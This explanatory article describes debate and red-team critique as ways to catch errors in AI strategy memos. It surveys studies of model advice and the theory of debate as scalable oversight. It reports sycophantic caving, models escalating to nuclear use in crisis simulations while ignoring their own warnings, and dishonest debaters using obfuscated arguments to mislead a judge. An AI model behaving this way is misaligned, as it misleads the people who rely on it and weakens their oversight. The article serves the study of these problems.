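# Debate and red-team challenge as a way to find errors in AI-generated strategy analysis

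## What it means to challenge an AI's strategy analysis

Debate and red-team challenge are methods of finding errors in an analysis. A person or a second AI model tries to show that the analysis is wrong, and whoever must act on it reads the criticism before deciding. Armies and intelligence agencies used such methods on their own plans long before modern AI. Managers and officials now ask large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) which market to enter, which investment to make or which policy to adopt, so the methods have a new use in checking the answers. These answers read well but can be badly wrong. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) found that three AI research agents each produced acceptable work on fewer than one in six consulting tasks.

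A strategy analysis is a recommendation about what an organisation should do, based on facts, forecasts, assumptions and a comparison of options. *Decision Quality*, a guide from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, lists six ingredients of a good decision: a correct framing of the problem, feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to act. An AI model can supply most of these, but it cannot supply the commitment, and it has to guess the values unless someone states them.

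### Kinds of error, and what settles them

In an invented case, a maker of bakery ovens asks a model whether to enter a neighbouring country, and the model writes a memo recommending that the firm open its own sales subsidiary there. The memo makes 40 claims, and 5 of them are wrong, each in a different way. The recommendation also weighs individually sound considerations poorly against each other, a fault that isn't in any single claim.

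| Kind of error | In the invented memo | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The country has 14,000 bakeries (the trade register lists 9,000) | The register, in minutes |
| Wrong arithmetic | 3,000 ovens a year at €20,000 each make a market of €600 million (the product is €60 million) | A recalculation, in seconds |
| Invalid inference | The market grows 8% a year, so a newcomer's sales will grow 8% a year | A careful reading of the step |
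| Unsupported assumption | The main local supplier will not cut its prices | The lack of evidence shows at once; only time shows what the supplier does |
| Omitted option | The only ways in are a subsidiary or an acquisition (a local distributor would also do) | Someone who knows the trade |
| Poor weighing | Speed of entry matters more than the strain on cash, for a firm with thin reserves | Expert judgement and the owners' own priorities |

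Software can already do much of the work of checking facts and figures. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific papers that tests equations with computer algebra, recomputes numerical claims in code and retrieves cited papers to see whether they support the text. It is harder for a human reader to notice which facts need checking. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) found that deep research agents often fill gaps with unsupported material that looks professional. Small errors can also have large consequences. In a task that Asthana and colleagues set on freight costs at a packaging firm, a single miscalculated revenue figure would lead the firm to commit roughly €4.5 billion of capital spending on a faulty basis.

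A memo can pass every mechanical check and still be shallow, so Asthana and colleagues scored each report with both yes/no checks, about 15 per task, and ratings from former consultants on qualities such as the rigour of the reasoning. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.80), so the quick checks give some indication of the qualities the consultants rated, but they can't replace an expert.

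A reader can check whether a memo supports an assumption, even when nobody can yet know whether the assumption will prove true. The supplier in the invented memo may leave its prices alone, but the claim that it will still counts as wrong because the memo presents it as established and offers no support. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, builds a procedure on this point. A reviewer lists the propositions that must be true for a strategy to succeed and grades the evidence for each as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. The claim about prices would be graded "asserted", which is not good enough to base a decision on. Janssen warns that the grades are not probabilities of success, and nobody has yet tried the scheme across organisations.

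Weighing is the hardest to settle. Some weighing errors are visible in the text. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that AI research agents sometimes acknowledge counterevidence during the analysis and then ignore it in the conclusions. But a challenger can't look up how much cash a gain in speed is worth. Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully settle the question either. As Texas McCombs points out, there are no facts about the future, and the outcome of a decision does not determine its quality, since even a reckless entry can succeed.

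### Three arrangements for a challenge

The cheapest challenge needs only the user. The model gives its answer, the user disputes it, and the model replies again. The user may assert the opposite ("the market is too small") or only express doubt ("are you sure?"), and may or may not give a reason. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, distinguish three outcomes: the model corrects itself, capitulates or holds. A bare count of changed answers mixes up corrections with capitulations, so researchers track two numbers, the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and the cave rate (the share of right answers that the model abandons). If *a* is the share of answers that were right at the start, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate, then the change in accuracy, as *Room to Reconsider* (2026) sets it out, is

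(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

and the challenge helps only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Suppose the oven maker disputes all 40 claims one after another, and the model corrects 60% of its wrong claims and caves on 10% of its right ones. It repairs 3 of the 5 errors and spoils, on average, 3.5 of the 35 sound claims. The memo gets slightly worse, although the model corrected itself six times as readily as it caved.

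In the next arrangement, a model (the proposer) writes the memo and a critic attacks its analysis. The critic, which may be another copy of the same model, a different model or a person, reads the memo and any available sources and writes down objections. The reader, or the proposer in a second draft, then deals with them one at a time. This produces a list of possible faults but no verdict on the recommendation. Much depends on the critic's instructions. A devil's advocate must argue against the favoured option whatever they believe, whereas the critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) can agree with the proposer.

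A critic assigned to attack a plan is a red team in the old sense. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), written for civilian as well as military readers, gives red teams the job of challenging assumptions, finding flaws in logic and identifying other options, which covers half of the table above. AI developers mostly use the phrase for testing whether an attacker can get a model to produce something unsafe. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes this narrowing of red teaming from critical thinking about plans to a search for flaws in individual models. A red team for the oven maker asks whether bakeries will buy the ovens, which a model can get wrong even if it passes every security test.

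The most elaborate arrangement adds a judge. In the standard form, two models receive a question with two possible answers, and each argues for one of them. They exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and then a judge who took no part in the exchange picks an answer. The judge is usually a weaker model, standing in for a person who knows less than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this form on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In some of these tasks, the judge cannot see the source text, only passages that the debaters quote and a tool verifies. Elasky and colleagues use a looser form in which a proposer writes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees. Both speak at the same time in each of two rounds, and the judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

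For the oven maker, one model would argue for entering the country and the other for staying out, and the judge would be a chief executive who has read neither the trade register nor the supplier's accounts. A judge can reach the right verdict without learning that the market figure was wrong by a factor of ten. Scoring the judge also requires a known right answer, which is the main reason most experiments use mathematics, code or quiz questions instead of strategy.

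Many papers also use "debate" to mean a discussion among models with no judge. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of one model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every copy sees all three latest responses and answers again. The group's answer is then usually decided by majority vote. No model in such a group is assigned to oppose the others, and once the copies have read one another's responses, three matching answers may reflect one copy's opinion that the other two adopted. A result about discussion is therefore weak evidence about debate before a judge, and vice versa.

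### What a fair test compares

If the memo improves after a challenge, the arguments may have caused the improvement, or the models may simply have spent longer on the question. Experimenters separate these explanations by running the same questions under other conditions.

In one condition, the judge decides without a debate. The judge either answers the question without help or sees the proposer's answer with no arguments for or against it, and Elasky and colleagues measure both. An executive who reads an AI's memo and then decides is in the second position, so a debate is worth holding only if it improves on that result.

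Another condition is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and faces no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used it as the baseline for debates between people. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the answer, so the adviser defends the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Open consultancy instead lets the adviser choose the answer. This is also closer to ordinary use, since a model that has recommended entry will go on to defend it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a stricter variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each side but neither adviser has seen the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy comes from the two sides answering each other.

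Discussion among models should be compared with an independent vote. Three agents over three rounds produce nine answers, so *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares them with a majority vote over nine answers drawn separately from the same model. Batra and colleagues keep effort equal in a different way. Their control group answers the same questions for the same number of rounds, but each agent reconsiders only its own responses, without seeing those of the other agents.

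*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) shows why such a control matters. On 4,900 questions, the accuracy of a group of agents' majority vote rose from 76.22% to 77.35% after the agents read one another's reasoning. Agents that reconsidered alone also reached 77.35%, and the exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than reconsidering alone. For a critic of the memo, the matching control would be to ask the proposer to recheck its own work for as long as the critic ran, which few people who recommend a second model have tried first.

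### Detection and false alarms

The critic reads the oven maker's memo and raises 12 objections. Four are valid, and each identifies a different wrong claim. The critic misses the fifth error, which concerns the local distributor, so the detection rate (the share of real errors that the challenge finds) is 80%. The other 8 objections, two thirds of the total, are false alarms because the claims they dispute are sound. Neither number means much without the other, since a critic that objected to all 40 claims would have a perfect detection rate.

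Measuring how many errors a reviewer finds, or how many false alarms it raises, requires knowing where the errors are. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 30 scientific papers and counted how many each reviewing system found. They also gave the systems clean copies to see what they flagged. The count of false alarms is less certain when nobody planted the errors, because the answer key may be incomplete. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing in the answer key. Two thirds were legitimate concerns that the key had missed or recorded at a different level of detail, and only 13% were factually incorrect. An answer key for a strategy memo would miss even more fair objections, so a reported false-alarm figure for strategy work would probably be too high.

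The share of objections that are false alarms also rises with the quality of the memo. The critic attacked 8 of 35 sound claims, or 23%. At the same rates, a better memo with one error in 40 claims would draw about 9 false alarms and have an 80% chance of drawing one valid objection, so only about 1 objection in 12 would be valid. Tools that look for fabricated citations have the same problem. When 2% of citations are bad, only about 16% of the best tool's alarms are real, according to *HALLMARK* (2026).

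The nearest measurement of how long a false alarm takes to check comes from software. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the Chinese company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm from an automatic bug finder. At that rate, the 8 false alarms would take between 80 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. The reader doesn't know in advance which 8 they are, so they have to check all 12 objections, spending two to four hours to get four corrections. Strategy objections could easily take longer. A programmer can trace the code, but checking a warning that the supplier might cut its prices may take a week of calls to customers and still end in a guess.

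Sorting objections by the critic's own severity labels saves the reader only a limited amount of work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one model reviewed another's work and marked 70% of its correct findings as major or critical, along with 55% of its false ones. If the same rates held for the 12 objections to the memo, a reader who opened only those marked major or critical would read about 7 and find about 3 of the 4 valid ones.

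False alarms can do harm beyond the time spent checking them. The reader may accept one and strike out a sound claim, which makes the memo worse, or may stop reading objections altogether. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying outsiders for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions had driven the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

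Asking the critic to be more cautious has a drawback, because detection and false alarms tend to rise and fall together. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a prompt change that helped models catch more of the difficult errors in legal citations also increased false alarms. *HALLMARK* recommends accepting the extra alarms when missing an error would be much worse than having to sort through them, and a person will do the sorting. A firm about to spend millions on a subsidiary is in that position, provided that someone there has time to review the objections and can tell good ones from bad.

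## Errors found in AI strategy advice

How much a challenge can achieve depends on the errors that AI strategy advice contains. The best-known test is an experiment that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran in 2023 on 758 of its own consultants, who worked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it still shows what happens when professionals receive a persuasive wrong answer.

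### A case built to mislead GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports the results of an experiment with consultants. About half of them (373) worked on a case about a fictitious company with three brands, one each for men, women and children. Each consultant had to recommend which brand the chief executive should invest in to increase revenue, and give reasons, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. According to BCG, the designers made the case complex enough for GPT-4's first answer to be wrong.

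One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and about 30 minutes of training. The training included an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and a warning not to rely on it heavily for such problems.

| Group | Correct brand | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

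The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner than those without it but were wrong more often. According to BCG, many of them accepted its answer at face value and said afterwards that they had found its reasoning very convincing. The GPT-4 group that received training did worst, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that training hurt performance is therefore much weaker than the evidence that GPT-4 did.

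The graders scored coherence without knowing which brand was correct. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher than those without it. An executive who reads such a memo doesn't know the correct answer either, and can't tell from the quality of the argument whether the recommendation is right.

BCG chose a case on which GPT-4 would fail, so these figures don't measure how often it gave bad strategy advice in general. The other half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks in developing and launching a new shoe, and those with GPT-4 produced clearly better work than those without it. The brand case does show a specific kind of error. GPT-4 gave too little weight to the interviews, which supported a different conclusion from the figures in the file.

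### Leanings that models share

Few strategic questions have an answer as clear as that. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, looked instead for patterns in what models recommend. They put seven common dilemmas to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and made them choose one of two options each time:

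- exploring new markets or exploiting the existing business
- centralizing or decentralizing authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation (a distinctive product at a higher price) or commoditization (a standard product at low cost)
- automating work or augmenting it, which means using technology to help employees instead of replacing them

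Each system answered 50 times. On most of the dilemmas, nearly all the systems favoured the same side, whereas a system with no preference would have split its answers about evenly. The systems overwhelmingly recommended differentiation, augmentation and a long-term focus. They disagreed only on whether to explore or exploit.

Changing the prompt did not reliably correct ChatGPT's preference for certain answers. In more than 15,000 trials, the researchers told ChatGPT that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, promised it a reward or reversed the order of the options. None of these changes altered the share of answers favouring differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. On the other five dilemmas, the answers shifted by 22% on average, sometimes towards the usual choice and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from reversing the order of the options, which made the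 usual answer 19% less likely. Another 15,000 trials added context, from a one-line mention of the industry to a detailed description of the organization. This shifted the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina attribute the leanings to training text, in which words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" sound good and "commoditization" sounds bad. This is plausible, but they don't describe any test of it.

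A leaning toward differentiation may not be an error. There is no reason to assume that half of all companies should compete on price, and if most companies do better by differentiating, a model that knows nothing about a particular company should recommend differentiation every time. The more serious problem is that the answers changed little from one company to another. If differentiation suits 70% of companies, a model that always recommends it gives bad advice to the other 30%, and those companies can't tell from the advice that they are exceptions. Walmart and Costco, both mentioned in the study, built very large businesses on low costs. A second model with the same leaning is also unlikely to challenge the recommendation to differentiate.

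It is an error for an AI's recommendation to change with the order in which a manager lists two options, because the order has no bearing on which is better. If reordering them produces opposite answers, at least one answer is wrong or the choice was too close to justify a firm recommendation. A user can check for this in a minute by swapping the options and asking again, without knowing the right answer.

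When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation and the lowest costs. They call this the "hybrid trap" because the two strategies need conflicting capabilities, and a company that attempts both may achieve neither. This advice is also hard to challenge, because it includes both options and leaves a critic little to argue for.

### Business plans and forecasts

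Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) reached more favourable results in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. They took ten business plans from applicants to a European startup accelerator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. Five had been accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5, an even older model than GPT-4, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investing experience rated the plans, and were randomly shown either the entrepreneur's version or the model's.

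On average, the evaluators rated the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. The researchers had already corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar, so cleaner writing doesn't explain the difference. The higher ratings came from the five applications the accelerator had rejected. For those it had accepted, the two versions scored about the same.

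In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the venture capitalists and angel investors on the judging panels. On a standard measure of agreement, the model's scores matched the investors' better (0.51) than individual investors' scores matched one another (0.25). But this comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the researchers averaged the model's scores and the investors' scores before comparing them, which removes much of the noise that makes two individual investors disagree.

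Both studies treated investors' opinions as the right answer. Those opinions matter because startups need investors, but they can't show whether a plan would have worked. BCG's graders also preferred the AI-assisted arguments, including those for the wrong brand.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested models against real outcomes because agreement between models and experts may only reflect shared biases. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the result. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised. For 346 managers and three investors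 with MBAs, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

This is strong evidence that a model can do one part of strategy analysis, forecasting, better than experienced people. It is weaker evidence about a model's ability to make recommendations, because the researchers supplied the options and a single measure of success. Even the best model put about 21% of the pairs in the wrong order. No crowd of forecasters or team of people and models beat the best model working alone.

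### Decisions in simulated companies

A strategy usually involves a series of decisions that limit one another, unlike a forecast, which is a single judgement. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years, setting prices, forecasting sales and dividing a limited research budget between two technologies. The established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at the start but declines from around the fourth year. The new one needs several years of investment before it pays off. Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company and its products so that the models could not just recall published solutions.

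Each run's score was the average of three measures, total profit, total revenue and the new battery technology's revenue in the final year, each scaled in proportion from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students playing for the first time. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the students' average. These later models made good profits from the old batteries but invested too little in the new ones. In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on the new technology because the lead times were long.

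The low scores may partly reflect a disagreement about goals. The instructions did not say what to maximize, so a model that prioritized profit would score poorly for a defensible choice. Allen and McDonald therefore repeated the test with an instruction to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so the unclear goal explains little of their weakness. o3-mini did much worse, spending so heavily on the new technology that the simulated company lost money and fired it. The comparison with the students is rough, because they were taking a course on innovation and probably expected the old technology to decline.

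Romasanta, Thomas and Levina also tested GPT-5, and the systems in their study almost always favoured the long term. In the battery simulation, however, GPT-5 cut long-term investment. A model's answer to a short, general question may therefore be a poor guide to what it does with a budget and a set of accounts, so a critic needs to examine the actual plan. The best results in the simulation usually came from protecting the old business while investing early in the new one, so doing both isn't always a trap.

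*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how models weigh conflicting advice, which is close to what a judge does after a debate. The model plays a chief executive who must move capital between business units after reading recommendations from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. Fixed rules then score the plan, and they usually accept more than one strategy because several may be reasonable.

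Most of the plans were feasible. The most common failure was moving too little money for the company's situation, and each of the five models did this in 3 to 5 of the 13 scenarios. Some models went wrong by following a single adviser. In one scenario, the company had about eight months of cash left and a lot of debt. Its head of marketing wanted to move 20–25% of capital quickly into a growing unit. The head of finance warned that a large shift could cause trouble with lenders, and the head of technology said the unit could absorb only 6 percentage points without new infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% and scored 54 out of 100, while GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85.

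Claude 3.5 Haiku could also be too cautious. In another scenario, a unit the company had been funding heavily lost 35% of its potential market. The model moved only 3% of capital, on the grounds that the unit still had long-term potential, and scored 35.

These results are weaker evidence than the battery simulation. All five models were small or old, each attempted each scenario only once, and no people took the test. Dai and colleagues also set the thresholds for whether a plan was bold enough. They report that models which engage more with conflicting advice tend to act less decisively, but the five models' average scores don't show this. The two models that scored highest for combining the advice also scored highest for boldness.

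### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. News reports on the study included Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026).

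Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game replaced the model's action with a more violent one, as it sometimes does to simulate accidents. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never reached it.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Those games also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to time pressure.

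No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, however small, even when it was losing. The models chose from a list that included these actions, so the problem was not an overlooked option, as it was with the distributor in the oven maker's memo. A critic who only checks whether the analysis mentions every option would miss it.

The models sometimes wrote warnings in their reasoning but did not act on them. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A critic can catch this kind of error by comparing the reasoning with the decision.

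It's harder to say whether the escalation itself was a mistake. Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its open-ended games against the other models, so the policy often worked under the rules of the game. No people played the same games. Payne instead compares the models with history, and by that standard they used nuclear weapons remarkably often. He also cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Semafor points out that the scenarios were extreme, often with a regime facing a first strike or annihilation, and that the models weren't the companies' most capable versions. Few business decisions have stakes like these, so the rates of escalation are weak evidence of how a model would handle, for instance, a price war.

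### How each study decided what was right

These studies found different errors partly because they used different standards of correctness.

| Study | Errors it found | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Too little weight on evidence that changed the meaning of the figures | The answer that the designers built into the case |
| Romasanta, Thomas and Levina | Similar advice for different companies, and answers that depended on option order | Nothing; they compared answers with an even split and with one another |
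| Csaszar and colleagues (2024) | No specific errors, only higher or lower ratings | The opinions of investors |
| Csaszar and colleagues (2026) | Wrong forecasts | The money that each project raised |
| Allen and McDonald | Too little investment in future growth | Profit, revenue and new-technology revenue, with equal weights |
| Dai and colleagues | Too little money moved, reliance on one adviser, neglect of earlier decisions | The researchers' scoring rules |
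| Payne | Frequent escalation, no concessions, warnings not acted on | Nothing; he compared behaviour with history and theory |

Most of these are errors of weighing, the hardest kind for a challenger to settle. None of the studies counted factual errors, although Dai and colleagues checked whether the money taken from some units equalled the money given to others.

The standards also differ in whether anyone could apply them before acting on the advice. In the brand case, a critic with the same file could have pointed to the interviews, and most consultants without AI found the right answer there. On Kickstarter, a critic could question a forecast, but nobody could know whether it was wrong until the fundraising ended. In the battery simulation, a critic could point out that the plan gave up future growth for present profit, but only the company's owners could say whether they wanted that.

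## Theory: when an argument tells a judge something new

Researchers have studied when two debaters who know more than a judge can lead the judge to the right verdict. They have proved both encouraging and discouraging results, each of which depends on assumptions that a dispute over strategy may not satisfy.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to grade directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Unlike in most later experiments, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

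The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and fail for others. Where it holds, a model trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because an opponent can easily win by refuting a lie.

In one example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections until one side has no answer, instead of listing all the merits of both places. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. In the same way, a weak player of the board game Go can't evaluate a champion's move but can count the score after two champions have played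 the game out.

A dispute over a large quantity can narrow quickly to one item that the judge can check. Suppose the oven maker's critic knows that the memo's figure of 14,000 bakeries is too high. The proposer must split the total between two halves of the country. If the total is inflated, at least one half is inflated too, and the critic names it. The proposer then splits that half, and so on. If each split halves the number of alleged bakeries, only one is left after 14 splits. The chief executive only has to check that the parts add up at each step and phone to find out whether the last bakery exists. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

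They also connect debate to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Let the judge be an algorithm *H* that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time. With one debater, the judge can handle any question whose solution is easy to check once someone supplies it. With two debaters who make one statement each, the side arguing for "yes" on a question *q* wins if

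∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, some statement *x* convinces the judge whatever reply *y* the opponent gives. Debates with more turns can settle a wider range of questions. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so it shows what a weak judge could learn in principle.

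A small experiment in the same paper shows why debaters must commit early. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 74.4%. It rose to 88.9% when the liar also had to name its false digit in advance, because it could no longer adapt its argument to the pixels already revealed. This is a reason to make the proposer of a strategy memo write down its claims and figures before the critic speaks.

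### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials of the game with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, by changing the rules, but they could not fix what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew which step was at fault.

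Prime numbers again give the clearest example. A fast test can show that a very large number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has none, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that each range contains none. At least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which. No known method can do that in a practical time on an ordinary computer for numbers of the size used in cryptography, so the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere.

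Barnes and Christiano considered this example too distinctive to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. Their physics arguments were harder to recognize. In these, the debater supports its answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer is relying on a number of false but reasonable-sounding claims. A model can produce such an argument unintentionally. The critic of a long memo with many linked assumptions can face much the same problem.

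The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. Suppose the case for opening a subsidiary depends on all 40 of the memo's claims being true, and the claims are independent of one another. If each claim is 99% likely to be true, the case is 67% likely to hold, but if each is 98% likely, that falls to 45%. To decide whether the case is more likely right than wrong, the judge would have to tell a 1% doubt from a 2% doubt on claim after claim. Barnes and Christiano found that their honest debaters often needed the judge to be at least 99% confident at the final steps, and thought this was probably unreasonable.

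They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. An expert may rightly be 90% confident because of long experience, yet be unable to break that experience into steps a layperson could check. This applies to much business judgement. For example, someone with 30 years in the bakery trade may correctly predict that a newcomer will struggle and still lose the debate.

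### Making the proposer find the error

One solution is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. Under this requirement, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side with the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even if its computing power is limited. But writing out the whole argument takes most of the effort that debate would otherwise save.

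*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the argument short by changing who has to locate the mistake. A prover breaks the problem into smaller claims. An estimator gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to explain where a flaw might be. The prover then picks one claim, argues that its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down further in the next round. The prover earns a reward when the new estimates are inconsistent with the old one in the direction it predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimates.

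Obfuscation now gives the prover very little advantage. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The claim the prover picks will probably be true, and the estimate will then be only 10 percentage points off. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Similarly, a code reviewer can ask for more tests of a suspicious section without having found a bug in it.

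Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a truthful prover can win against any estimator if it can break the problem down suitably. They also prove that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one that obfuscates, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. Their bound on the estimator's effort grows at least eightfold with each extra claim in a single step, so the prover has to present 40 claims as a tree with only a few branches at each step.

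The guarantee for truthful provers has two main conditions: the prover must know the correct answer to every smaller claim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't produce a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would take critical flaws in about a sixth of all the studies, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a chain of claims that must all hold, ρ equals the number of claims, so a 1% doubt about each of 40 claims can become a 40% doubt about the conclusion.

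The estimator can defeat an unstable argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its claims, even if every claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol can't distinguish sound arguments of this kind from unsound ones. A firm that rejected unstable arguments would reject many bad plans, but also some good ones in which everything has to go right.

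The theorem is also recent. The main result in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects. The theorem shows that the rewards push debaters towards correct answers on average over many debates in training, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in a single debate, such as one a chief executive might hold about a memo.

### Whether a forecast narrows to something checkable

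A dispute over the number of bakeries can narrow to one address because the bakeries already exist. The memo's claim that the main local supplier will not cut its prices depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

A debate about a forecast can still narrow to the evidence for it. The critic might ask what the supplier did when the last foreign firm arrived. If old price lists show that it cut prices by 15% within a year, the judge can check the lists. Predicting the supplier's next decision from that episode still takes judgement. The judge has learned from the debate that the memo was overconfident, but not what the supplier will do.

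It often helps to replace a forecast with a question that can be answered now. Nobody can check today whether the supplier will cut its prices, but anyone with the accounts can calculate whether the subsidiary would survive a 15% cut. The dispute is then about costs, margins and cash, most of which the firm already knows. If the plan would survive a cut that size, the forecast matters much less.

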